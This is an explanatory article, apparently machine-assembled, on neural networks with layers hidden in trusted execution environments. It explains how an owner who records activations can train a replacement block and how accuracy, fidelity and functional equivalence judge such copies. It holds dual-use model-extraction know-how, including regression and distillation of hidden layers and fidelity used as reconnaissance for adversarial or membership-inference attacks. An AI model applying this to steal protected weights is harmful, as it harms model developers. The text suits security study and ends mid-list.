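# Fidelity and task accuracy as success criteria for replacing a shielded block of a neural network

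## Partly shielded networks and the data that crosses the boundary

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a large set of numbers learned from examples. Good weights are expensive to produce, and a developer who ships a network inside a phone app or a camera gives every customer a copy. Some developers therefore keep a few of the network's layers inside secure hardware that the customer cannot read, and run the rest outside it. The customer can often still see the numbers that enter and leave the shielded layers. With enough recordings of both, someone can train a substitute for those layers.

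Whether the substitute succeeds depends on its maker's goal, which may be correct answers on the task, the same answers as the original on the inputs the product usually receives, or identical output on every possible input. A substitute can meet one of these goals and fail another.

### A network as a chain of blocks

A network computes in layers. The input, say a photograph, enters as a long list of numbers. Layer 1 turns that list into another list, layer 2 works on the result, and so on until the last layer produces the answer. The list that passes from one layer to the next for a given input is an *activation*. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, an early system for running part of a network in secure hardware, write the step at layer $l$ as

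$$a^l = f(W^l a^{l-1} + b^l)$$

where $a^{l-1}$ is the activation arriving from the layer before, $W^l$ is that layer's table of weights, $b^l$ is a list of constants (the biases), and $f$ is a fixed non-linear function. A common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Nearly all the work lies in the multiplication. In one image-recognition network, VGG16, Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, found that the non-linear steps took about 1.5% of the computation on a single processor thread. The function $f$ holds no secrets either. What the developer wants to hide is $W$ and $b$.

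The network can be divided into *blocks*, each made up of one or more consecutive layers and treated as a single function from an input vector to an output vector. The other blocks depend only on the vector they receive, so anything that computes the same function as a block can replace it, even with different weights.

### Why developers hide only part of the network

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for networks that run on the customer's own device, points out that this arrangement keeps personal data on the phone, avoids the wait for a distant server, and lets the feature work without a connection. But the developer does not control the device that holds the model. Encrypting the model file gives only limited protection, because the processor needs the unencrypted weights in memory when it computes. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier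 study in which most mobile apps left their models unprotected, and the others encrypted the files but still left the weights readable in memory.

A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, closes that gap. It is a part of a processor whose memory and computation the device's owner cannot read, even with full control of the operating system. Arm's version, TrustZone, is common in phones, and Intel's SGX is used in some laptops and servers. Researchers have found ways to leak data from TEEs through side channels (indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing), but most people who design these systems treat the TEE as if it leaked nothing.

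Putting the whole network in the TEE lets the device's owner see only the input and the final answer, but it is slow. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gives the slowdown as up to 50 times, citing Tramèr and Boneh. Tramèr and Boneh compared a network on an unprotected graphics processor (GPU) with the same network inside SGX on an ordinary processor, and the GPU had at least 50 times the throughput. A good part of that factor therefore comes from giving up the GPU. Limited memory made the problem worse. SGX processors of the time set aside 128 MB of protected memory and slowed down badly beyond it, and Mo and colleagues put the TEE memory of phones and similar devices at around 16 MB.

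Those numbers are old. More recently, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, tested image networks on a laptop with an SGX processor and a consumer GPU. Their system, which disguises the weights so that the GPU can do the work, ran 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than an unprotected network and 8 to 9 times faster than one run entirely inside the TEE. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that full shielding is roughly 22 to 43 times slower than no protection, so it is probably still slow on this kind of machine, though this estimate does not appear in the paper.

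The slowdown is much smaller when the accelerator can work inside the protected area. Wang and colleagues ran entire language models in TrustZone on a small development board and gave the TEE secure use of the board's neural processing unit, a chip designed for neural network arithmetic. Compared with an unprotected run, the wait for the first word grew by 5.2% to 28.3% on average, depending on the model and benchmark, and later words came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. The slowdown can be even smaller in data centres. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of 1% to 3% for a well-configured system and 30% to 40% for stock software. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also reports a small loss, 4% to 8%, on the previous generation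 of NVIDIA chips.

The case for hiding only part of a network still holds, but only on cheap and ordinary devices. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *TEESlice* that consumer GPUs lack TEE functions, and that in June 2024 a GPU with them cost about $30,000, against less than $2,000 for a good gaming card. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) reports that microcontrollers, at the bottom of the range, have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory, while even compact networks need orders of magnitude more. TZ-LLM is still a research prototype, but if designs like it reach ordinary phones, the argument for splitting networks on phones will weaken considerably.

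Developers who split a network disagree about where to cut. Zhang and colleagues sorted the published designs by whether the TEE holds the layers nearest the input, the layers nearest the output, randomly chosen layers in between, the weights of largest magnitude, or all the non-linear steps, in which case the exposed weights are disguised. All the designs are meant to ensure that the exposed part helps a thief no more than the network's final outputs alone would.

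### Four layers, with the third one shielded

In a four-layer network whose developer has put layer 3 in the TEE, layer 3 is the *shielded block* and the complete original network is the *victim model*. Layers 1 and 2 run on the phone's ordinary hardware and produce the activation $a^2$. The app writes $a^2$ to memory it shares with the TEE, which reads it, computes layer 3 and writes $a^3$ back. Layer 4 then runs on the ordinary hardware and produces the network's output.

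The owner controls everything outside the TEE. That means the owner can read the weights of layers 1, 2 and 4, all three activations $a^1$, $a^2$ and $a^3$, and the final scores. What stays hidden is $W^3$ and $b^3$, along with anything that exists only partway through the computation, such as $W^3 a^2 + b^3$ before ReLU acts on it. (Had the developer shielded three consecutive layers as one block, the two activations between them would be out of sight too.)

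Some numbers small enough to check by hand may help. Let $a^2$ have three entries and $a^3$ two. The hidden weights are the rows (1, 0.5, −1) and (0, 2, 1), and the hidden biases are 0 and −1. For a certain photograph $a^2$ comes out as (2, 1, 0.5). Inside the TEE the first row gives 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 2 and the second gives 0 + 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Both are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and $a^3$ is (2, 1.5). The owner can write down

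(2, 1, 0.5) → (2, 1.5)

and that is one recorded input-output pair, also known as a *paired activation*. In a real network each side may run to thousands of numbers, but a pair is never more than this: what went in, and what came out for that same input.

One recorded input-output pair constrains the weights very little. A layer with weight rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1.5, 0) and no biases produces exactly the same pair as the hidden layer, but the two layers differ on other inputs. Given (0, 1, 0), the hidden layer returns (0.5, 1) and the alternative returns (0, 1.5), so recording the pair for that input too would have ruled out the alternative.

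The example assumes that the owner can read both ends of the pair, which many designs prevent. One method is masking. Tramèr and Boneh have the TEE add a random vector $r$ to a layer's input $x$ before sending it to the GPU, so an observer sees only noise. Because the layer's multiplication is linear, the GPU returns the result for $x$ plus the result for $r$. The TEE has already computed the result for $r$ and subtracts it. Masking takes time, though, and *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) masks only the activations that would reveal most about the training data.

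Other designs return no activations from the TEE. In *MirrorNet* (2023), data flows into the TEE and only the final prediction comes out, so an owner would never see $a^3$. DarkneTZ shields the last layers, so the owner can pair an activation with a final answer but never with another activation. Even designs that shield middle layers are seldom as simple as the example. SOTER, for instance, also multiplies the exposed layers by a scalar to conceal their weights, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The owner can therefore read the activations on both sides of a shielded block only in designs that return the block's output unmasked.

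### Training a substitute from the recordings

The danger in those designs, as *TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) argues, is that an attacker who monitors what enters and leaves the shielded layers can "build and train substitute layers to replace the corresponding layers in the TEE". A block trained for this purpose is a *replacement block*. The paper uses this argument to motivate its own design, in which data only ever travels into the TEE, but gives no measurements to support it. It also directs the argument at DarkneTZ, which is slightly odd because DarkneTZ, as Mo and colleagues describe it, returns only the final result. The argument fits the four-layer example much better and is hard to fault there, because the owner has both the input and the output of the shielded block each time it runs, which is the data needed to train a replacement.

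There are two main ways to train the replacement block $g$. *Regression* adjusts the weights of $g$ to reduce the average of $\lVert g(a^2) - a^3 \rVert^2$, the squared distance between its output on each recorded $a^2$ and the corresponding recorded $a^3$. It does not use the network's final answer.

*Distillation* trains the replacement block to reproduce the whole model's answers. With the block placed between layers 2 and 4, the complete copy runs on an input, and training adjusts the block until the copy's final answer agrees with the victim's. The block's own output may differ from $a^3$, provided layer 4 turns it into the same answer.

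The theft experiments of Zhang and colleagues are close to distillation. Their attacker starts from a public network, copies in whatever the design leaves exposed, and trains on inputs that the victim has labelled. They assume that the victim returns only a label ("cat") without scores, which was true of all 24 Android apps they checked. A label gives the attacker less to learn from than the full vector that regression gets for every input. In the four-layer example the difference is smaller than this suggests, because layer 4 runs unshielded and the owner can read its scores even if the app displays only a label.

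### Recording what happens, or choosing what to ask

Both methods need data, and its source matters a lot. *Passive collection* means recording activations from ordinary use without choosing the inputs. The recorded pairs therefore reflect the product's *deployment distribution*, the mix of inputs it receives in ordinary use. For an app that identifies plants, those inputs are leaves and flowers, mostly in decent light, and almost never a chest X-ray. The X-ray is an *off-distribution input*. The shielded block would return some vector for it, but the recordings contain nothing like it, so training gives the replacement no direct guidance on what to return.

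Someone who chooses the inputs has an advantage over someone who only records them, because they can query the model where the recordings are sparse. Security researchers usually let the attacker choose inputs, though the limits vary. Mao and colleagues allow any number of queries with any inputs, and their system applies a new mask to each input so that choosing inputs carefully doesn't help the attacker. Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who crafts the queries carefully but can make only as many as 1% of the size of the training set. A defence that survives chosen inputs will also survive passive collection, but the reverse may not hold. A replacement trained on passive recordings may also be worse than one whose maker could query any input.

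Liu and colleagues describe substitute layers with "similar functionality" but do not specify how similar they must be, or on which inputs. Someone who wants a free plant identifier and someone who wants to find photographs that fool the original app could train the same replacement block from the same recordings, and that block might be good enough for one purpose but not the other.

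## Three meanings of a successful copy: accuracy, fidelity and equivalence

Researchers who study model theft call the plant thief's goal accuracy and the goal of the person hunting for deceptive photographs fidelity. The usual source for these terms is *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). The paper studies victim networks that outsiders can only query, but its definitions also fit a partly shielded network. Once the replacement block is in place, anyone who has both networks can compare the copy with the victim one input at a time.

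### The definitions

Let $V$ be the victim and $C$ the copy. Each takes an input $x$ and returns a list of scores, one for each possible answer, and $\arg\max$ picks the answer with the highest score. *Task accuracy* is the probability that the copy's top answer is correct:

$$\text{Accuracy}(C) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\left[\arg\max C(x) = y\right]$$

Here $y$ is the true label, and $(x,y)\sim D_A$ means that the input and its label are drawn at random from the task distribution $D_A$. The formula does not include the victim, so a copy can be more accurate than the victim, and a thief would normally welcome that.

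*Fidelity* compares the copy with the victim:

$$\text{Fidelity}(C,V) = \Pr_{x\sim D_F}\left[S(C(x),V(x))\right]$$

$D_F$ is the distribution of inputs the attacker cares about, and $S$ is a rule that decides whether two outputs match. Jagielski and colleagues use label agreement, where two outputs match if their top answers are the same. The true label doesn't matter, so if the victim labels a nettle as a mint, the copy matches it by doing the same.

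*Functional equivalence* requires that $C(x) = V(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$, the set of all possible inputs. The definition involves no probability, and the full list of scores must be identical. An equivalent copy has a fidelity of 1 on any distribution and exactly the victim's accuracy. A copy with a fidelity of 1 on one distribution is not necessarily equivalent, because it can match the victim on every plant photograph and still differ from it on a chest X-ray.

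Jagielski and colleagues use the term "fidelity" a little inconsistently. In their abstract, they describe it as matching the victim "on any input", which sounds like equivalence, but their formula defines it over a chosen distribution of inputs. The formula is the better definition to use.

### Why identical weights are out of reach

Jagielski and colleagues also define *exact extraction*, in which the copy has the victim's architecture and all of its weights. They call this "purely a strawman", because for many kinds of network, including those that use ReLU, an attacker cannot tell from inputs and outputs which of many possible sets of weights the victim has.

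Rescaling is the simplest example of this. Suppose the TEE holds a block of two layers, and one neuron in the first (one row of weights with its bias) has weights (1, 0.5, −1) and bias 0. The next layer multiplies that neuron's output by 3. For the incoming activation (2, 1, 0.5), the neuron computes 2 and contributes 6 to the next layer. If we double the row to (2, 1, −2) and halve the 3 to 1.5, the neuron computes 4 and still contributes 6. The two versions agree on every other input as well, because doubling ReLU's input doubles its output. Any positive factor $c$ works in place of 2, provided that the bias is also multiplied by $c$ and the outgoing weights are divided by it.

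Reordering neurons has the same effect. If two neurons in the first layer swap places, and the next layer swaps the weights it applies to them, the output stays the same. A layer of 64 neurons has about $10^{89}$ possible orders. Adding a dead neuron, which never contributes to the output, also changes nothing. The most an attacker can learn from inputs and outputs is which family of indistinguishable networks the victim belongs to. This matters little, because every network in the family produces the same outputs.

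In the four-layer example, the shielded block is a single layer, and the owner can read its output directly. Doubling a row of $W^3$ would double an entry of $a^3$, and swapping two rows would swap two entries, so either change would show up in the recordings. Rescaling and reordering hide the true weights only where a neuron's output stays inside the TEE, which requires a block of at least two layers.

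### What a percentage needs beside it

Accuracy and fidelity both measure how often the copy's output matches a reference on a sample of inputs. Anyone reporting "95%" therefore has to specify the inputs, the reference and what counted as a match.

| Criterion | Inputs | Reference | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Labelled examples of the task | True label | Same top answer |
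| Fidelity | Any stated distribution | Victim's output | A chosen rule, usually same top answer |
| Functional equivalence | Every possible input | Victim's output | Identical output |
| Exact extraction | None | Victim's weights | Identical weights |

Fidelity can depend heavily on the inputs used to measure it. When Jagielski and colleagues retrained a clothing classifier on its original training images, the copies agreed with the victim on 93.4% of ordinary test images but only 60.2% of random noise inputs. An attacker trying to copy the victim's mistakes would measure fidelity on natural data, while one preparing adversarial examples would measure it on slightly altered inputs.

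*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes fidelity as using the victim model's answers as labels, whereas accuracy uses the dataset's true labels. An attacker who records a phone app's activations also gets the victim's answer to every recorded input, but usually has no true labels. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, lists disagreement between two models among the measures that need no true labels and performance difference among those that do. An attacker who only wants accuracy may therefore find success harder to measure than one who wants fidelity.

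The matching rule can change a score substantially. One victim in the extraction experiments was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, was 84.2% when only its first guess counted and 97.2% when any of its top five did. Label agreement is a coarse rule for fidelity, because a victim that gives "mint" 51% and "nettle" 49% matches a copy that gives them 99% and 1%. Finer rules compare the full lists of scores. Jagielski and colleagues did this for one small network by checking how many bits of precision the raw scores shared.

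### How far apart the scores can be

If the copy and the victim face the same test inputs, their accuracies and their fidelity constrain each other. Let $p$ be the victim's accuracy, $q$ the copy's accuracy, and $F$ the fidelity under label agreement. On inputs that both get right, or both get wrong, the two accuracies gain or lose equally. The gap between them comes only from inputs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong:

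$$p - q = \Pr[\text{only } V \text{ right}] - \Pr[\text{only } C \text{ right}]$$

On all of those inputs the models give different answers, so the two probabilities on the right add up to at most $1 - F$. Neither can be negative, so their difference is no larger than $1 - F$ either, and

$$|p - q| \le 1 - F$$

A copy with 98% fidelity has an accuracy within two percentage points of the victim's, whatever the task. This is guaranteed only if fidelity and accuracy are measured on the same inputs.

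In the other direction accuracy promises much less. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates:

$$F \ge 1 - \left[(1-p) + (1-q)\right]$$

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* gives both limits, stated as the smallest and largest possible disagreement for two given error rates.

Take 100 test items and two models that each get 90 right. Their agreement depends on where the ten mistakes of each model fall:

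| Where the mistakes fall | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 10 items, same wrong answers | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Same 10 items, different wrong answers | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Independently of each other, on average | 81 | 18 | 1 | 81 to 82 |
| 10 items each, none in common | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

The row for independent mistakes matters most when reading a fidelity score. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that two models with independent mistakes agree on at least 81% of inputs if both are 90% accurate. If both are 50% accurate, the floor is 25%. A fidelity of 82% between two models that are 90% accurate is therefore no evidence of copying.

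The similarity survey describes a correction that places the observed disagreement between two models on a scale set by the smallest and largest disagreement their error rates allow. The scale runs from 0, where the models agree as often as possible, to 1, where they agree as rarely as possible. Jagielski and colleagues report a victim with 95.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A copy made with 4,000 queries had 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% fidelity. Given those accuracies, fidelity could have been anywhere from 89.04% to 97.54%. The corrected disagreement is about 0.42, whereas independent mistakes would give roughly 0.95. The copy therefore reproduced a fair part of the victim's particular behaviour, but much less than 93.99% fidelity suggests.

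### Where accuracy and fidelity conflict

When the victim answers an input correctly, a copy that gives the same answer scores on both accuracy and fidelity. When the victim is wrong, the correct answer counts only toward accuracy and the victim's answer counts only toward fidelity. The two scores can therefore add up to at most $1 + p$, where $p$ is the victim's accuracy. If the victim is 90% accurate, a copy may reach 100% accuracy with 90% fidelity, 90% accuracy with 100% fidelity, or 95% on both, but not 95% on one and 96% on the other.

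A drawing in Jagielski and Papernot's *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (2020) illustrates the conflict. The victim is a straight line meant to separate red crosses from blue dots, but it puts two crosses and two dots on the wrong side. A slightly different line makes the same four mistakes, so it has perfect fidelity on these points. It is not equivalent to the victim, because the two lines would classify a point in the gap between them differently. A third line has perfect accuracy on these points, so it disagrees with the victim on the four that the victim gets wrong.

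In practice, accuracy and fidelity conflict little until the copy gets good, because a poor copy can improve both by learning the task. Jagielski and colleagues made copies for CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers using 250 to 4,000 queries. The two scores were within one percentage point of each other in every case, even where both were close to 53%.

Fidelity is slightly higher than accuracy in all of those cases, and there is a simple way to interpret the difference. Inputs that both models get right count towards both scores. What remains of fidelity is the victim's mistakes that the copy repeats, and what remains of accuracy is the victim's mistakes that the copy corrects:

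$$F - q = \Pr[\text{mistake repeated}] - \Pr[\text{mistake corrected}]$$

For the CIFAR-10 copy above, the difference is 0.70 percentage points, and the victim is wrong on 4.25% of inputs. The copy repeated the victim's mistakes on at most about 2.5% of inputs, in which case it corrected the other 1.8%. So it reproduced at most 58% of the victim's mistakes, and possibly as few as 16%. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from published averages, but a copy with 94% fidelity can clearly still miss a large part of what makes the victim distinctive.

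### Theft and reconnaissance

Jagielski and Papernot match the criterion to the attacker's motive. An attacker committing *theft* wants accuracy, because the goal is to have the service without paying for it. *Reconnaissance* means studying the victim model to attack it later, which calls for fidelity. The later attack might use adversarial examples or membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Functional equivalence is the extreme case of fidelity, and it also lets the attacker inspect the copy's internal activations for attributes that the victim model learned unintentionally.

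Accuracy suits someone who wants a free plant identifier, but it suits a thief less well if the thief's customers already depend on the original's answers. Suppose a chain of garden centres has used the app for years to label its stock photographs, and the app always mistakes one ornamental grass for another. The chain's stock lists now contain that mistake, so a rival who sells the chain a copied model as a drop-in replacement has to repeat it. A more accurate copy would start filing the same plant under a different name. The rival therefore needs fidelity, even though the motive is money.

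Overall fidelity would not be a very good test for this thief either, because a copy can score 94% and still fail to reproduce half of the victim's mistakes, as in the CIFAR-10 figures. A better test, which the definition allows, would restrict $D_F$ to inputs that the victim gets wrong, or to the plants in the chain's catalogue. The rival does not need functional equivalence, which would also require the copy to match the victim on inputs the system will not receive, such as chest X-rays.

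A thief may also want to avoid fidelity, because mistakes shared with the original are evidence of copying. A thief who expects to end up in court would prefer a copy that is accurate but makes different mistakes. Some researchers have also experimented with watermarks, which Jagielski and Papernot describe as an attempt to claim ownership of stolen models.

Fidelity is the right kind of criterion for reconnaissance, but label agreement may be the wrong way to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues note that membership inference benefits when the copy closely replicates the victim's confidence, which label agreement ignores. The attacker's motive is a reasonable first guide to the criterion, but settling on one also requires knowing whose answers the copy must match, on which inputs, and how closely.

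### Why a test set cannot establish equivalence

A claim of functional equivalence covers every possible input, and checking it can be infeasible even with the complete weights of both networks. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking equivalence is NP-hard for networks whose inputs are lists of zeros and ones. This means that a fast method for checking it would also give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

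Their proof starts from a known hard problem, subset sum, which asks whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given target $T$. They build a small network with one input for each number, where 1 means that the number is in the selection and 0 means that it is not. Let $s$ be the sum of the selected numbers. If all the numbers are whole, the network can return

$$\text{ReLU}(s - T + \tfrac12) + \text{ReLU}(s - T - \tfrac12) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s - T)$$

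which is 0.5 when $s$ equals $T$ and zero for every other whole number. Take the list 3, 5, 8, 13 with the target 10. None of the 16 possible selections adds up to 10, so the network returns zero on all of them and is equivalent to a network that always returns zero. With the target 11, the selection 3 and 8 works, and the two networks differ on that one input and nowhere else. Sixteen inputs are easy to try. With 100 numbers there are about $10^{30}$, and a quick test for equivalence would amount to a quick way of solving subset sum.

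The set of allowed inputs also affects how hard it is to test equivalence. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show that when inputs can be any real numbers, there is a fast test for networks with one hidden layer, but the problem is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one. This means it is among the hardest problems for which a "no" is easy to check, and here a single input on which the networks differ is enough for a "no". The fast test does not contradict the subset-sum proof, which also uses a network with one hidden layer, because the difficulty there came from restricting inputs to zeros and ones. Once fractions are allowed, selecting 10/13 of the number 13 gives exactly 10, so the difference from the zero network is easy to find.

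A shielded block with a single ReLU layer would therefore be easy to check over all real inputs if its weights were known, while blocks of two or more layers can be hard to check. The hard cases that Stargalla and colleagues construct have the form of a two-layer block, with a set of ReLU neurons feeding another ReLU.

Checking equivalence remains hard even if small differences are allowed. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within a chosen distance of each other on all inputs is coNP-complete. Restricting the networks may help. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a fast test for networks with a particular "bottleneck" architecture and generic weights (roughly, weights free of special coincidences), but the problem becomes coNP-hard if either condition is dropped. These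 hardness results concern the worst case. Assuming P ≠ NP, they rule out a fast method that works for all networks, but many trained networks may still be easy to compare.

Someone testing a replacement for a shielded block can only query the victim, because its weights are hidden. Jagielski and colleagues describe a class of networks, $3k$ neurons wide, that output zero everywhere except in a tiny region of the input space. With $k = 10$ and inputs of 8-bit precision, finding that region could take $256^{10}$ queries, or about $10^{24}$.

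A test set can support a weaker claim than equivalence. If the copy and the victim agree on all of 10,000 random test inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of the distribution those inputs came from. That is a strong fidelity result, but it gives no information about inputs outside that distribution, however large the test set is. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of model-stealing research, notes that researchers measure functional equivalence and fidelity with the same metric, fidelity. A paper that claims "functional equivalence" from test agreement alone has therefore shown only fidelity.

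A claim of equivalence is better founded when it rests on how the copy was made. Jagielski and colleagues' method directly recovers the weights of a network with one hidden layer. Under their assumptions, which include very precise outputs, there is a mathematical argument that the copy should be equivalent up to rounding errors. But these errors grow with the size of the network. On handwritten digits, an improved version of the method agreed with the victim on 100% of test images for networks of 50,000 and 100,000 parameters, but on 99.31% for one of 400,000. The disagreements refute equivalence for the largest copy. The perfect scores don't prove it for the smaller ones, though together with the mathematical argument they make it quite believable.

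### What published attacks report

Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour and examined the 47 whose methods attack image classifiers by training a substitute. They checked whether the papers reported accuracy, fidelity and transferability, which is the share of adversarial examples made on the copy that also fool the victim. No metric appeared in all 47 papers. Accuracy was the most common, but it is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the victim's accuracy. Fidelity was often missing. They collected transferability scores from 12 papers, but the settings differed so much that the scores could not be compared.

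Even papers that report the same metric may not be comparable, because their attackers start with different advantages. Oliynyk and colleagues sort the attacks by the data the attacker has, by whether the victim returns labels, probabilities or explanations, and by whether the copy has the victim's architecture. That gives 24 combinations. No combination contains more than 11 of the 47 papers, and six contain none. The tasks are also mostly easy, with 45 papers using CIFAR-10 or one of two sets of small greyscale images. Only 18 papers made clear whether the copy started from a public pre-trained network, which can be a large advantage.

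Their main recommendation on scoring is to report accuracy and fidelity together, along with the victim's own accuracy, and to leave a dataset's standard test set intact. They also want researchers to state what the attacker knows and how many queries the attack may use, compare attacks only when they make the same assumptions, and publish negative results. For transferability, they suggest borrowing the stricter testing methods from research on adversarial examples.

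These demands seem sensible, and the problem extends beyond image classifiers. Foerster and colleagues, who work on recovering weights directly, found that some reported improvements came from comparing networks of different sizes, or from comparing networks trained on random data with networks trained on standard benchmarks.

However, the survey's categories do not cover the shielded block. The survey assumes that the victim is hidden behind a service and returns some form of final answer, and Oliynyk and colleagues deliberately exclude side-channel attacks. An attacker who reads the activations on both sides of a shielded block fits none of the 24 combinations. This attacker can also calculate the block error, which has no column in the survey and is the distance between the replacement block's output and the shielded block's output for the same input.

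## Judging a block by its own output or by the whole network's answers

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy and the victim give the same answer. It suits a whole network because the answer is a label, which either matches or doesn't. A block returns a vector, and a replacement trained from recordings will nearly always differ from the shielded block at some decimal place, for example by returning (2.0001, 1.5) instead of (2, 1.5). Counting exact matches would give almost every replacement a score of zero. A useful score for a block has to measure the distance between the two vectors, and someone has to decide how much distance is acceptable.

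### Relative squared error

Raw distance depends on the scale of the block's output. Missing by 1 is a serious error if the true output has length 2 and a trivial one if it has length 200. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, who replaced blocks of language models at Apple, therefore divide the squared distance by the squared length of the true output and average over the recorded inputs:

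$$E(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lVert g(z_i) - f(z_i)\rVert^2}{\lVert f(z_i)\rVert^2}$$

Here $f$ is the original block, $g$ is the replacement and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the inputs. A perfect replacement scores 0, and a block that always returns zeros scores 1. Because the errors are squared, a score of 0.01 means that the output is typically off by 10% of its length.

The score also depends on what counts as the block. Most language models have *residual connections*, which add a block's input to its output, so the block only has to compute a correction. Sakamoto and colleagues include the added input in $f$. If the correction is a tenth of the output's length, a replacement that just passes its input along scores 0.01. A score of 0.01 would be a much better result for a block without a residual connection.

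To judge the replacement by final answers instead, we put $g$ in the network where $f$ was and measure the fidelity of the whole copy. A block with a lower error probably gives a higher fidelity on average, but for a single input, neither measure determines the other.

### A large error that changes nothing, and a small one that changes the answer

In the four-layer example, the shielded layer 3 returned (2, 1.5) for one photograph. Suppose layer 4 turns a vector $(u, v)$ into two scores, $u$ for mint and $3.9 - u$ for nettle, giving $v$ a weight of zero. The photograph scores 2 for mint and 1.9 for nettle, so the app answers "mint". The table compares three possible replacements for layer 3.

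| Block | Output | Relative squared error | Mint | Nettle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded original | (2, 1.5) | 0 | 2 | 1.9 | mint |
| Replacement A | (2, 4) | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | mint |
| Replacement B | (1.9, 1.5) | 0.0016 | 1.9 | 2 | nettle |
| Replacement C | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 3.9 | nettle |

Replacement A has 625 times the error of B, yet the network returns exactly the original scores with A, while B changes the label. A and C have the same error, but the network gives opposite answers with them.

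Weights of exactly zero are rare in trained networks, but many changes to a layer's input still don't affect its output. A final layer that turns 4,096 numbers into 1,000 scores has at least 3,096 independent directions in which its input can change without affecting any score. ReLU also removes some changes, since it outputs zero whether a sum is −3 or −1.

We can work out how small an error must be to leave the answer alone. Let $m$ be the lead of the victim's top score over a rival, and let $w$ be the difference between the two rows of weights that produce those scores. An error $e$ in the block's output changes the lead by $w \cdot e$, so the rival cannot overtake as long as

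$$\lVert e \rVert < \frac{m}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

For the photograph, $m$ is 0.1 and $w$ is (2, 0), so no error shorter than 0.05 can change the answer. If the victim had scored mint 2 points ahead, the limit would have been 1, and B would not have changed the answer. Block error therefore can't guarantee fidelity unless the victim's leads are also known. A replacement with a modest error may match the victim on every photograph where the lead is large and still differ on many where it is small. An average error is even less informative, because it can be low while a few inputs have very large errors.

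### What later layers do to an error

Layer 4 takes the shielded block's output directly as input, but in a deeper network an error in that output passes through more layers. If the next layer multiplies by a weight table $W$, an error $e$ becomes $We$. ReLU can shorten an error but never lengthen it, so each layer multiplies the error's length by at most the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. If that factor is 1.2 in each of 30 layers, the error may grow up to 237 times, and if it is 0.8, the error shrinks to about a thousandth of its size or less. The 237-fold growth is a worst case, which would require the error to point in each layer's most sensitive direction.

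Residual connections make it harder for an error to disappear. A layer that computes $x + F(x)$ passes on the full error in $x$, plus whatever change that error causes in $F(x)$. The error shrinks only if the two partly cancel.

Replacing several blocks adds another source of error. Suppose replacements $g_1$ and $g_2$ stand in for two consecutive blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$. The error after both is

$$\left[g_2(g_1(x)) - f_2(g_1(x))\right] + \left[f_2(g_1(x)) - f_2(f_1(x))\right]$$

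The left bracket is the new error that $g_2$ makes, and the right bracket is what the original second block would have made of $g_1$'s error. If every replacement adds an error of length at most $\delta$, and every original block stretches errors by a factor of at most $s$, then after $n$ blocks the total is at most

$$\delta\,(1 + s + s^2 + \dots + s^{n-1})$$

For 28 blocks, this comes to about 9.5$\delta$ if $s$ is 0.9, 28$\delta$ if $s$ is 1, and 134$\delta$ if $s$ is 1.1.

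Even this may be optimistic if $\delta$ comes from recordings. The recordings pair $f_2$'s true inputs with its outputs, but in the assembled copy $g_2$ receives the slightly wrong vector $g_1(x)$, on which nobody has trained or tested it.

### Three ways to fit a hidden layer of a language model

*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests replacement blocks in five language models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. A customer such as a hospital can't send its data elsewhere, so it runs a vendor's model on its own machines and wants to adapt the model to its needs. The vendor hides some layers in secure hardware and leaves the rest open. The attacker knows the architecture of the hidden layers, reads the vector they return, and starts from a substitute with random weights.

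They compared three training targets:

- *SEM* is the regression method described earlier, fitted to the hidden layers' own output.
- *FT-closed* is distillation from the whole model's output, with the exposed layers frozen.
- *FT-all* uses the same target but trains the exposed layers too.

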